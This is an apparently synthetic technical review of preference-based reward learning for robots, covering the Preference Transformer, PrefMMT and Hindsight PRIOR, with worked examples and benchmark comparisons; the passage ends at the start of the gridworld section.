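# Hindsight and attention-based priors on which states drive human preferences about robot behaviour

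## How robots learn rewards from comparisons, and why a label does not say which moment mattered

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot, or any other program that acts, from a person's comparisons of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, a rule that gives a number to whatever the robot does in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Writing this rule is often the most difficult part. It is hard to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of sensor readings, for example, and a robot trained on a rough substitute may score highly without doing the job. But people can usually recognise good behaviour when they see it, so a person watches two short clips of the robot and picks the better one, and a program works out a reward function from many such choices.

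Each choice gives roughly one bit of information about a pair of clips that may contain dozens of movements. Several methods published since 2023 try to learn more from each choice by estimating which moments in a clip mattered to the person. The estimate serves as a prior, an assumption that guides learning where the choices don't settle which reward is right. It is useful if it lets the robot learn a good reward from fewer comparisons. It is harder to test the separate question of whether the estimate matches what the person had in mind.

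### From clips to a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) sets out the procedure that later work builds on. At each time step $t$, the robot is in a state $s_t$ (for example, its joint angles and the positions of nearby objects) and takes an action $a_t$. A segment is a short sequence of these state-action pairs, which a person sees as a clip of one or two seconds. The person says which of two segments is better, or that they are equally good, and this answer is recorded as the preference label.

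A neural network, the reward model $\hat r$, takes one state-action pair and outputs a number. Adding up the numbers over a segment $\sigma$ gives the segment's return:

$$\hat G(\sigma)=\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)$$

The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise comparison, turns two returns into the probability that a person prefers segment A to segment B:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{\hat G(A)}}{e^{\hat G(A)}+e^{\hat G(B)}}$$

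The predicted probability that a person prefers one behaviour to another depends only on the difference between their returns, much as the expected result of a chess game depends on the difference between the players' ratings. Equal returns give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95.

Training adjusts the reward model so that these probabilities fit the labels. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labelled pairs:

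$$L=-\sum\big[y_A\log P(A\succ B)+y_B\log P(B\succ A)\big]$$

Here $y_A=1$ and $y_B=0$ if the person chose A, and both equal one half for a tie. The loss on that pair is 0.31 if the model gave the person's choice a probability of 0.73, and 0.69 if it gave a probability of 0.5.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy, the rule by which the robot picks its actions, to collect as much of the learned reward as possible. The reward model and the policy are trained at the same time, because a better policy produces new kinds of behaviour that the reward model also needs labels for. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start instead, the results were sometimes bizarre. In the video game Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it played endless rallies. When labels arrived throughout training, 700 human comparisons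 nearly matched the performance of training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks.

The return counts every step of a segment equally. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this treats the person as indifferent to when things happen within the segment. Later papers use the same design as a baseline and call the reward Markovian because it depends only on the present state and action.

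### Grasp or lift

Suppose that in segment A a robot arm approaches a cup, grasps it and lifts it. In segment B the arm approaches the cup, pushes it and stops. A person prefers A. One reward model gives 1 to the grasp and 0 to everything else, and another gives 1 to the lift and 0 to everything else. Both give A a return of 1 and B a return of 0, so both predict the person's choice with a probability of $e/(e+1)\approx 0.73$ and have the same loss of 0.31. But if the arm approaches the cup, grasps it and drops it in a new segment C, the first model gives C a return of 1 and the second gives it 0.

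| | Grasp model | Lift model |
|---|---|---|
| Return of A (approach, grasp, lift) | 1 | 1 |
| Return of B (approach, push, stop) | 0 | 0 |
| Return of C (approach, grasp, drop) | 1 | 0 |
| Probability that A beats B | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Probability that A beats C | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Probability that C beats B | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The grasp model assigns the same reward to dropping the cup as to lifting it, so a policy trained on that model gets no extra reward for holding on.

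The training rule does not separate the two. The slope of the loss with respect to the reward of a single step is $-(1-P(A\succ B))$ for every step in A and $1-P(A\succ B)$ for every step in B. If all rewards start at zero, the label therefore raises the rewards of the grasp and the lift by the same amount and lowers those of the push and the stop by that amount. The approach occurs in both segments, so its two changes cancel. Which reading the network ends up with depends on the other clips in the data, its random starting point, and how it generalises from one state to similar ones. Deciding how much each step contributed to the label is called credit assignment.

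More labels can resolve this ambiguity. If the person also compares A with C and prefers A, the grasp model has a loss of 0.69 on that pair and the lift model has a loss of 0.31, so training favours the lift model. But this requires a pair of clips that distinguishes the two models, and a real task has far more than two candidate moments.

Another way to find out which moment mattered is to ask about shorter clips, or even single frames. Christiano and colleagues tried this on their robotics tasks and concluded that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Their raters needed a while just to understand a short clip, and longer clips were more informative per comparison, though less so per frame. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) also got better results from longer segments than from single steps, and attributes this to the context that a longer segment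 provides. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues instead that comparisons of single states can be easy to collect and give a richer training signal, using a video game frame as its example. That may well hold for a game whose screen shows the whole situation, but a still of a gripper closed around a cup doesn't show whether the cup is about to rise or fall. A longer clip is easier to judge, but the reason for the judgement is then harder to recover.

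### What a prior on importance adds

*Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024) describes the general form of the grasp-or-lift problem. Many reward functions give the preferred segments a higher return. Plenty of labels will rule out the bad ones, but with few labels the choice among them becomes arbitrary. Training may then produce a reward model that gets the returns right on the labelled segments but distributes the reward wrongly within them, and such a model fails on unlabelled behaviour.

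A prior on importance gives each step a weight, which estimates how much that step mattered to the preference, and favours reward models that agree with the weights. If the lift has a weight of 0.8 and the approach and the grasp have 0.1 each, a single label would be enough to favour the lift model over the grasp model. The prior helps only if the weights are right. If the grasp had the 0.8 weight but the person cared about the lift, the same label would lead the robot to the wrong reward, and more quickly than without the prior.

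The methods differ in where they get the weights. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) learns the weights and the reward together from the labels, while Verma and Metcalf take the weights from a network that predicts the robot's motion. Other methods use later events in the recording or similarity to expert demonstrations. Many of the techniques come from work on other problems.

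### Attention, world models and return redistribution

Attention is the central operation of the transformer, a type of neural network for sequences that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, designed for machine translation. For every position in a sequence the network computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. To produce the output at position $i$, it compares the query at $i$ with the key at every position $j$ and converts the results into attention weights:

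$$w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the keys. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. If the scaled comparisons for approach, grasp and lift come to 0, 1 and 2, the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. They always lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, which makes it tempting to read them as shares of importance.

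Attention weights need careful interpretation. A transformer has many sets of them. The encoder of the translation model had six layers with eight parallel attention operations in each, so anyone who wants a single number per step has to decide how to combine the weights. Designers can also mask later positions so that the output at a given step depends only on what came earlier. Without the mask, the weights reflect the whole clip. A large weight means only that the value at that step contributed heavily to some output, and what this is evidence of depends on the task the network was trained for. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned interpretability as a possible side benefit because many of the attention patterns seemed to follow the structure of sentences.

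A world model is a network trained to predict the next state from past states and actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) traces the idea to an early control system by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a separate module learned to predict future inputs. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) made the idea influential in deep learning. Their system compressed each image of a video game into a short code and used a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of the past, to predict future codes. They then trained an agent inside these predictions, aiming to transfer what it learned back to the game.

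A running summary does not preserve a separate link to each past state. *Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions* (Robine, Höftmann and colleagues, 2023) replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, which has direct access to earlier states, and outperformed previous methods on a set of Atari games that allows only a small amount of play. Such a model gives every past step an attention weight, which could serve as an importance weight, and it needs no human labels because the robot's own recordings supply the correct predictions. But those weights come from predicting motion, and the moments that help most with that may not be the ones a person cares about.

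Return redistribution deals with rewards that arrive late. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 10 at the end of an episode if the cup is on the shelf, and nothing before then. Learning which early action earned the 10 can take a very long time. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove that for temporal-difference learning, a standard family of methods, the number of updates needed to correct the initial error grows exponentially with the delay. They address this by splitting the return among the steps. They train a recurrent network to predict the final return at every step, and each step receives the change in the prediction as its reward. If the prediction is 2 after the approach, 7 after the grasp and 10 after the placing, the three steps receive 2, 5 and 3. If the last prediction is only 9, an extra reward of 1 at the end makes up the difference.

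Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing reward within an episode leaves the same policies optimal because the episode's total stays the same, so a poor split slows learning without changing its goal. On 52 Atari games, their method learned faster than the baseline in 32 and ended with higher scores in 29. The improvement was clearest in games with long delays, such as Bowling. They also warn that redistribution can introduce spurious rewards. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a simpler version that gives every step an equal share, which is a useful control for testing whether a cleverer split helps.

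Preference labels resemble delayed rewards because feedback comes only after the clip ends. But a label only shows which of two segments was preferred, so it does not provide a total reward to split, as a game does. Verma and Metcalf therefore split the return that the reward model predicts, and this prediction changes during training. The proof about optimal policies does not automatically carry over, since it requires every episode to keep its true total reward exactly.

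### Do people judge by a few salient moments?

Unequal weights would make most sense if people judged a clip by a few of its moments. Kim and colleagues say that people do, citing *Evaluation by Moments*, a 2000 review chapter by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Verma and Metcalf cite studies of selective attention to argue that people take in only the parts of a behaviour they need in order to evaluate it.

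*Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) reports one of the founding experiments in Kahneman's line of work. In it, 32 students watched short films without a plot, some pleasant (penguins diving off a glacier) and some unpleasant (an amputation), each in a short version or one about three times as long. The students moved a slider while watching to record how they felt, and after each film they rated the experience as a whole. The experiment tested whether people add up their feelings over time, giving every moment equal weight as a reward model does when it computes a return, or average their feelings from a few remembered moments.

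The sum of two snapshots, the strongest feeling and the final feeling, correlated with the overall rating at 0.78 for pleasant films and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. Once the analysis accounted for both, the length of the film made almost no difference. Fredrickson and Kahneman also summarise an earlier study by Varey and Kahneman, in which participants judged someone else's experience from a list of discomfort scores. This task is closer to judging a robot. Participants considered the series 2-5-8-4 less bad than 2-5-8, although it only adds more discomfort to the shorter series.

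This is weaker support for importance weights than the citation suggests. The most striking evidence against adding up concerns duration, but the two segments in a robot comparison normally have the same length. For clips of equal length, summing the moments and averaging them give the same ranking, so the snapshots need to be compared with the average, and the two predict evaluations about equally well. Fredrickson and Kahneman also calculated the average feeling during each film and found that it added nothing new. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-and-end score and the overall evaluation, which was large but comparable to that of the plain average. In everyday life the snapshots can do worse. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine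 outpatient care* cites research in three national samples in which the average over the whole day best predicted how people rated the day, and they largely ignored how it ended.

The students who watched the films were also reporting pleasure and discomfort, not judging how well anyone had performed a task. A person who wants a cup lifted probably does look for the lift, but they do so because of the task, and the psychology of remembered feelings adds little to that explanation. Finding out whether people comparing robot clips concentrate on a few moments, and on which ones, requires evidence from those comparisons.

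### The PEBBLE training loop and the test beds

Much of the later work starts from PEBBLE, a method Lee and colleagues designed for feedback efficiency, which means reaching a given performance with as few labels as possible. Its training loop runs as follows.

1. Before any labelling, the robot explores. It earns an internal reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, so that the first clips show varied behaviour instead of random twitching.
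2. The program selects pairs of segments, usually those on which the reward model is least certain, and the teacher labels them.
3. The reward model trains on all the labels collected so far, with the Bradley-Terry formula and the cross-entropy loss.
4. The program recalculates the reward of every step in the robot's stored experience, because the old values came from an outdated reward model.
5. Soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that can reuse old experience, improves the policy. The loop then returns to the second step.

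With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward in three simulated walking and running tasks. In the task with a four-legged robot, recalculating the stored rewards greatly improved performance, and the early exploration improved it further. Any importance prior added to PEBBLE therefore has to improve on a system that already uses its labels well.

The three walking and running tasks belong to the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies with a written reward for each task. Researchers score a policy by how much of that reward it collects. Meta-World is a collection of tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a door or pressing a button, and researchers usually measure the share of attempts that succeed. D4RL instead provides fixed recordings of behaviour, from which the policy must learn without any new practice. Its tasks include AntMaze,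 in which a four-legged robot navigates a maze, and locomotion with simple one-legged and two-legged bodies.

In most experiments on the first two collections, a program called a scripted teacher adds up the true rewards in each segment and prefers the segment with the larger total. This makes experiments easy to run and repeat, but as Kim and colleagues point out, the teacher weighs every step equally by construction. An importance prior that reduces the number of labels needed under a scripted teacher has improved feedback efficiency, but this doesn't show that the prior matches human reasons, because no person gave the labels.

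A benchmark's written reward can also differ from what people want. Lee and colleagues found that a two-legged robot trained on the official reward achieved the maximum score while walking on one leg, and they needed 200 of their own labels to teach it to use both. Kim and colleagues labelled clips from D4RL themselves and found that their choices often differed from those of a scripted teacher. In one AntMaze example, the scripted teacher's label was wrong because it did not account for the direction the robot was heading.

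## Preference Transformer: importance weights learned together with the reward

The Preference Transformer learns both the reward and how much each step of a clip counts from the same preference labels. Kim and colleagues designed it to drop the Markovian reward baseline's two assumptions, that a step's reward doesn't depend on earlier steps and that all steps count equally. They argue that a state often leaves out information that matters to the task. For example, a robot's joint angles don't record how many somersaults it has turned since it left the ground. People also watch a clip in order, so early events can change how they rate later ones.

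The model gives each step $t$ a reward $\hat r_t$, which depends on everything up to that step, and an importance weight $w_t$, which depends on the whole clip. The score of a clip with $H$ steps is

$$\hat G(\sigma)=\sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\,\hat r_t$$

This score replaces the return in the Bradley-Terry formula, and training minimises the same cross-entropy loss as before. Nobody labels the weights, so the network learns them only by learning to predict people's choices.

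### From a clip to a score

A clip enters the network as $2H$ lists of numbers, one for each state and one for each action. A causal transformer, which masks later steps, first processes these lists and produces one summary per step. The summary at a grasp, for example, can contain information about the approach before it but not about the lift after it.

The next part, which Kim and colleagues call the preference attention layer, turns each summary into a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value. The value is a single number, the reward $\hat r_t$. The layer has no mask, so it compares the query at each step with the keys at all steps, including later ones. For step $i$, the usual attention formula, without the division by $\sqrt{d}$, turns these comparisons into a row of attention weights $p_{i1},\dots,p_{iH}$.

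The output at step $i$ is $z_i=\sum_t p_{it}\hat r_t$, an average of the rewards weighted by that row. The score of the clip is the plain average of the $H$ outputs, and rearranging the sum gives the importance weights:

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} z_i=\sum_{t=1}^{H}w_t\,\hat r_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H}p_{it}$$

A step's importance weight is therefore the average attention it receives from all the steps in the clip. The layer has only one set of attention weights, and the averaging follows from how the model computes its score.

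The weights add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the rewards, not a total. Kim and colleagues describe the standard equal-weight model as the special case in which every weight is 1. Strictly, the closest the attention layer can come is a weight of $1/H$ for every step in a clip of $H$ steps. For 100-step clips, this gives the same score as the standard model if its rewards are 100 times as large as the standard model's.

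### A clip with three steps

Suppose a clip consists of an approach, a grasp and a lift, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The table gives the attention from each step to each of the three steps.

| | Approach | Grasp | Lift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from the approach | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Output 0.5 |
| Attention from the grasp | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Output 1.1 |
| Attention from the lift | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Output 1.1 |
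| Importance weight (column average) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 3 | |
| Weight times reward | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Score 0.9 |

The grasp's weight is $(0.2+0.8+0.8)/3=0.6$. Averaging the three outputs gives the same score as adding up the weighted rewards, $(0.5+1.1+1.1)/3=0.9$.

If the clip is compared with one that scores 0, the model predicts a 0.71 probability that a person will prefer the first clip. If the person does, the slope of the loss with respect to the reward of step $t$ is $-(1-P)\,w_t$, where $P$ is the predicted probability. The slope is −0.09 for the approach, −0.17 for the grasp and −0.03 for the lift, so the label pushes up the reward of the grasp six times as strongly as that of the lift. In the Markovian baseline, the same prediction would give all three steps a slope of −0.29.

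The preference label also affects the attention weights. In the preferred clip, the derivative of the loss with respect to $q_i\cdot k_t$ is $-(1-P)\,p_{it}(\hat r_t-z_i)/H$, and in the rejected clip the sign is reversed. Training therefore shifts attention towards steps with above-average rewards in preferred clips and below-average rewards in rejected clips, so a large weight can mark either a good step or a bad one.

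### The robot learns from the rewards alone

The weights $w_t$ affect the robot only through reward training, where they determine how strongly each preference label influences the reward of each step. To assign rewards to the robot's recordings after training, Kim and colleagues feed the model the 100 steps that lead up to each moment and use $\hat r_t$ at the last step as the reward for that moment. The policy learns from these rewards, without the weights.

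The labels constrain the products $w_t\hat r_t$, not the rewards themselves. A second model could give each of the three steps a weight of 1/3 and rewards of 0, 1.8 and 0.9. The products are still 0, 0.6 and 0.3, so both models give the clip the same score and predict the same preference, and the clip's label does not favour either one. But the first model's reward for the lift is three times its reward for the grasp, while the second model's is half. Policies trained on the two models could therefore behave quite differently. The grasp and lift models had the same ambiguity.

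Hindsight also affects the robot only indirectly. The weight of a grasp can depend on whether a lift followed, since the queries of later steps contribute to the average, but the causal transformer computes the grasp's reward only from that step and earlier ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that future work could use the weights directly, to choose more informative pairs of clips for labelling or to stabilise policy learning.

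### Results with human labels

Kim and colleagues tested the model on D4RL's recordings of AntMaze and of locomotion with the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. They also used recordings from Robosuite, a simulator in which a robot arm lifts a cube or moves a can to a bin. They labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs of clips per task themselves. Each clip lasted 100 steps, or about three seconds. Under their written instructions for AntMaze, labellers had to give first priority to reaching the goal quickly, and mark down a clip if the ant had fallen over or was heading the wrong way, even if it was closer to the goal.

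The experiments compared three reward models. The Markovian baseline was a small two-layer network. The second model was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, whose rewards depend on the past but all count equally in the preference score. The Preference Transformer's rewards also depend on the past, but each is weighted by its importance. Each model then supplied rewards to Implicit Q-Learning, an algorithm that estimates how good each recorded action was and imitates the better ones more strongly. A performance score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert, except in Robosuite, where the scores are success rates. All results are averages over eight runs.

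| | True reward | Preference Transformer | Markovian baseline | LSTM baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, human labels | 58.8 | 49.4 | 20.2 | 24.3 |
| AntMaze, scripted teacher | 58.8 | 50.0 | 26.3 | 39.0 |
| Locomotion, human labels | 84.4 | 83.7 | 62.4 | 71.0 |
| Locomotion, scripted teacher | 84.4 | 80.1 | 79.6 | 85.6 |
| Robosuite, human labels | 78.6 | 74.7 | 72.8 | 68.7 |
| Robosuite, scripted teacher | 78.6 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 73.4 |

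With human labels, the Preference Transformer had the highest average score in all three groups and, in locomotion, came close to the score achieved by training on the true reward. Its lead was largest in AntMaze. In the hardest maze, with varied starting points and goals, it scored 19.6, while the Markovian baseline scored 5.9 and the LSTM 0. Kim and colleagues also compared the trained ants by eye, in 40 sets of anonymised pairs, and preferred those trained with the Preference Transformer to those trained with either baseline.

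Most of the gap between the locomotion averages comes from one task. On recordings of a partly trained Hopper, the Preference Transformer scored 84.5 and the Markovian baseline 11.6, which accounts for 18 of the 21 points between their averages. The three reward models performed about equally well in the two Walker2d tasks. The Markovian baseline was also weak. In *Inverse Preference Learning*, Hejna and Sadigh (2023) tuned a Markovian reward model more carefully on the same human labels and trained it on random parts of each clip as well as whole clips. It scored 70.2 on that Hopper task. It averaged 87.8 in locomotion and 79.7 in Robosuite, both higher than the averages Kim and colleagues reported for the Preference Transformer. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports that a plain network performed more stably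 than a transformer when crowdworkers supplied the labels. Hejna and Sadigh did not repeat the AntMaze tasks, so the evidence for the Preference Transformer comes mostly from those tasks.

None of this measures feedback efficiency directly, because Kim and colleagues used a fixed number of labels for each task. Their results show which reward model did better with a given set of labels, but not how many labels the Markovian baseline would have needed to perform as well.

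### Where human and scripted teachers disagree

Kim and colleagues often disagreed with the scripted teacher in every group of tasks. In one AntMaze pair, the scripted teacher chose the clip in which the ant was closer to the goal but had flipped over, while the person chose the other clip. In a Walker2d pair, the scripted teacher did not account for the robot falling down.

The choice of teacher also changed which reward model looked best. In locomotion, the LSTM scored higher than the Preference Transformer with the scripted teacher (85.6 to 80.1) but much lower with human labels (71.0 to 83.7). The Markovian baseline dropped 17 points when human labels replaced scripted ones. A researcher who tested only with a scripted teacher would have concluded that the Preference Transformer added nothing in locomotion. Kim and colleagues concluded that tests with scripted teachers can mislead and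 called for new benchmarks.

Preference Transformer scored every policy by the task's written reward, including the policies that learned from human labels. The paper justifies this by the labellers' expertise in robotics, but those labellers had often disagreed with the written reward. A robot that gave up some speed to avoid stumbling, in line with the labelling instructions for Hopper and Walker2d, could lose points for doing what the labeller wanted. The visual comparisons in AntMaze avoid this problem, although the authors were again the judges.

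### Peaks at a turn and at a flip

To see what the model had learned, Kim and colleagues plotted the reward and the importance weight over time for two clips of an ant in a large maze. In the successful clip, the reward rose as the ant approached the goal, and the weight peaked when it turned right towards the goal. In the failed clip, the ant struggled to get out of a corner, then flipped over. The reward stayed low and fell further after the flip, and the weight peaked at the flip.

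The training rule would produce this combination of a low reward and a large weight in clips that tend to lose, because it moves attention towards their worst moments. Both peaks also match the labelling instructions, which single out direction and falling. But the evidence is limited to two chosen clips and some videos in which brighter borders mark larger weights. Kim and colleagues did not count how often the peaks fall on such events, or ask a labeller to mark the decisive moment before looking at the weights. The robot's motion also changes sharply during a turn or a flip, so the plots alone cannot establish that the weights reflect a person's reasons.

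### Did the weights help, or the history?

The Preference Transformer differs from the Markovian baseline in three ways: its rewards depend on the past, its steps have unequal weights, and it is a transformer. Removing one difference at a time (an ablation) could separate their effects, for example by keeping the causal transformer but fixing every weight at $1/H$. Kim and colleagues ran no such ablation. The LSTM baseline comes closest, since its rewards depend on the past and its steps are unweighted, but it is also a different kind of network.

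Their other results suggest that much of the Preference Transformer's advantage comes from its use of history. A scripted teacher treats all states as equally important, so its labels contain no differences in importance for the model to learn. Yet with those labels, the Preference Transformer still beat the Markovian baseline by 24 points in AntMaze, compared with 29 points with human labels. Kim and colleagues attribute this result to historical information, which can make the reward easier to learn from.

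The researchers also taught the simulated Hopper to do a double backflip. They labelled three rounds of 100 pairs of clips while Hopper practised. The Preference Transformer learned a reward that produced the double flip, but the Markovian reward failed. To reward the second rotation and not the first, a model has to keep track of how far the robot has already turned. This requires memory but not unequal importance weights.

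The policy received only the current state, even though its rewards depended on up to 100 steps of history. When Kim and colleagues added the previous step's predicted reward to the policy's input, the average score fell from 49.4 to 37.8 in AntMaze and from 83.7 to 76.9 in locomotion. They suspect this happened because Implicit Q-Learning was designed and tuned for policies without such extra information.

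Unequal importance could also come from how the score is defined rather than from separate weights. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the Preference Transformer next to regret-based models, which add up each action's advantage, meaning the long-term value of taking that action minus the value of acting optimally from the same state. An optimal action has an advantage of zero and a serious mistake has a large negative one, so serious mistakes dominate the score without attention weights. Kim and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches in future research.

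### When a wrong reward still gives a high score

A high D4RL score is evidence of a good reward model only if a bad one would have scored lower. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this by replacing every reward in the recordings with zero or the average reward, then training policies with advantage-weighted regression, which imitates recorded actions in proportion to how good they seem.

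On the recordings of the partly trained Hopper, the policy's return was 1,046 with the true reward, 1,127 with the constant one and 955 with zeros. On recordings that mix expert and mediocre behaviour, the returns were 623, 616 and 587, in the same order. When all rewards are equal, the algorithm imitates the recordings, which is often good enough. In a maze task where the recordings show a ball rolling between random points, the score dropped from 104 to about 56, because imitating aimless movement does not take the ball to a particular goal. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite these results as a reason for testing on Meta-World instead.

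*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) explains why some policies do better than the recordings they learned from. Algorithms that learn from fixed recordings usually avoid actions whose consequences the recordings don't show. Hopper and Walker2d recordings stop when the robot falls, so longer recordings tend to show better behaviour. A policy trained to stay close to what the recordings show will therefore tend to keep the robot upright, whatever the reward. If the recordings contain many different ways to stay upright, this tendency is no longer enough and the reward matters more.

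Li and colleagues' experiments included Implicit Q-Learning, the algorithm that Kim and colleagues used. They trained it with zero rewards, random rewards and the true rewards multiplied by −1. For these runs they also deleted the moments when the robot falls, and as a check they did the same with the true reward.

| Recordings | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated | True reward, falls deleted |
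|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, partly trained | 61.0 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 6.1 |
| Hopper, expert and mediocre | 109.2 | 52.8 | 60.5 | 94.5 | 77.9 |
| Walker2d, partly trained | 57.7 | 15.5 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Walker2d, expert and mediocre | 111.0 | 106.2 | 71.5 | 70.7 | 28.0 |

On the recordings that include expert behaviour, training with a wrong reward can still produce a high score. Walker2d reached 106.2 with no reward information. The low scores on the partly trained recordings may not be due to the wrong rewards. The last column shows that training with the true reward did just as badly once the falls were deleted, so the deletion alone could explain them. ATAC, another algorithm in the same study, gives a cleaner comparison because the deletion hardly affected it on the partly trained Hopper recordings. There it scored 99.4 with the true reward and between 48 and 77 with the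 wrong ones.

These results matter more for some of Kim and colleagues' tasks than for others. Their three reward models all scored between 108 and 111 on the Walker2d recordings with expert behaviour, but this is almost no evidence of the rewards' quality, because all-zero rewards do nearly as well. On the partly trained Hopper recordings, their scores ranged from 11.6 to 84.5 with the same data and algorithm, so the reward mattered. Neither Shin and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested AntMaze, but the three reward models' scores differed widely there too, which would not happen if the recordings made the reward irrelevant.

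### PrefMMT: separate attention over states and actions

The Preference Transformer treats states and actions as one sequence. In *PrefMMT*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a person judges the two together, for example by comparing a gripper's force with how much the object bends. They therefore built a three-stage network that separates the two kinds of data and then models how they interact.

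1. One transformer processes the sequence of states and another processes the sequence of actions. Each has three layers and a mask that hides later steps.
2. In a joint stage, the query at each state is compared with the keys of the actions up to that point, and the query at each action with the keys of the states. This is called cross-attention, because the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from the other.
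3. The network averages the two results into one reward per step, and the plain sum of these rewards is the score of the clip.

PrefMMT does not multiply the reward by a separate importance weight. Zhao and colleagues describe its sum of rewards as implicitly weighted, because attention shapes every reward in it. Unlike in the Preference Transformer, whatever emphasis the network learns is part of the reward and so reaches the policy. However, every stage masks later steps, so the emphasis on a grasp cannot depend on whether a lift followed.

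Zhao and colleagues used Kim and colleagues' human labels for AntMaze and locomotion and collected their own for four Meta-World tasks. They limited every method to 100 labelled pairs per task, again trained the policies with Implicit Q-Learning, and averaged the results over five runs. They also tested two reduced versions of PrefMMT, one without the cross-attention and one without the separate transformers for states and actions.

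| | AntMaze | Locomotion | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 48.8 | 76.0 | 62.6 |
| Markovian baseline | 17.3 | 69.5 | 63.3 |
| LSTM baseline | 9.4 | 66.9 | 62.4 |
| Preference Transformer | 41.1 | 83.0 | 62.3 |
| PrefMMT without cross-attention | 37.8 | 71.3 | 62.5 |
| PrefMMT without separate transformers | 37.9 | 78.4 | 62.2 |
| PrefMMT | 56.4 | 88.3 | 73.1 |

PrefMMT had the best average in every group and the best result in eight of the twelve tasks. It also beat the true reward on average. This is possible in AntMaze because the true reward there is zero until the ant is close to the goal, whereas a learned reward can guide the ant along the way.

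Results from the large mazes give some evidence that PrefMMT needs fewer labels than the Preference Transformer. In the large maze with hand-picked goals, the Preference Transformer scored 42.4 with Kim and colleagues' 1,000 labels and 18.2 with Zhao and colleagues' 100, while PrefMMT scored 41.0 with 100. In the other large maze, PrefMMT scored 38.6 with 100 labels, about twice the Preference Transformer's score with 1,000. Although the tenfold difference in labels is large, the comparison is rough because the two groups' runs also differ in other ways.

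The ablations are more informative than those for the Preference Transformer, but the results are odd. In AntMaze and locomotion, separating states from actions and adding cross-attention each did worse alone than the Preference Transformer, and only the combination helped. Zhao and colleagues take this as support for their two-level design. Network size may also explain the result, because the full model has more layers than either reduced version, and Kim and colleagues had noted that a deeper Preference Transformer could outperform their single-layer one. Testing a reduced version with as many layers as the full model would have helped to settle this. The ablations also don't test the effect of unequal importance, since all versions add up their rewards in the same way.

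For the four tasks in which another method scored higher than PrefMMT, Zhao and colleagues also compared the models' predicted labels with human labels on 50 new pairs of clips. In all four, PrefMMT's predictions correlated more strongly with the human labels than the higher-scoring method's did. A reward model can therefore match human choices better and still produce a policy that scores lower on the written reward, as the disagreement between human and scripted teachers would suggest.

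Their attention plots resemble those of the Preference Transformer, but they distinguish between states and actions. In a successful AntMaze clip, attention over states rose at step 23, when the ant turned towards the goal, and again at step 93, just before the last corner. In a failed clip, attention over actions jumped at step 53, when the ant flipped over, and remained high until step 84 while it struggled on the ground. In a window-closing task with a robot arm, the cross-attention rose when the arm started reaching for the handle and again when it started pushing. In a failed attempt at the same task, it was highest while the arm swung about without making progress. Zhao and colleagues conclude that attention captures what influenced the human judgements, but they chose the clips and interpreted the peaks themselves, with no record of which moments the labellers had considered important.

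## Hindsight PRIOR: reward targets from a world model's attention

Hindsight PRIOR takes its importance weights from a world model rather than from the preference labels, so it can learn them from all of the robot's behaviour, labelled or not. Verma and Metcalf tested an early version on a small grid in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2022) and rebuilt it for simulated robots two years later.

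### The gridworld version

In the 8-by-8 gridworld, an agent starts in the upper left corner and should reach the lower right corner as quickly as possible. The true reward of a cell is minus its distance from the goal, counted in horizontal and vertical steps. A scripted teacher compares two paths and prefers the one closer to the goal on average. The reward model learns from these preferences as in PEBBLE, but its loss has two extra terms, each based on a different estimate of which states matter.

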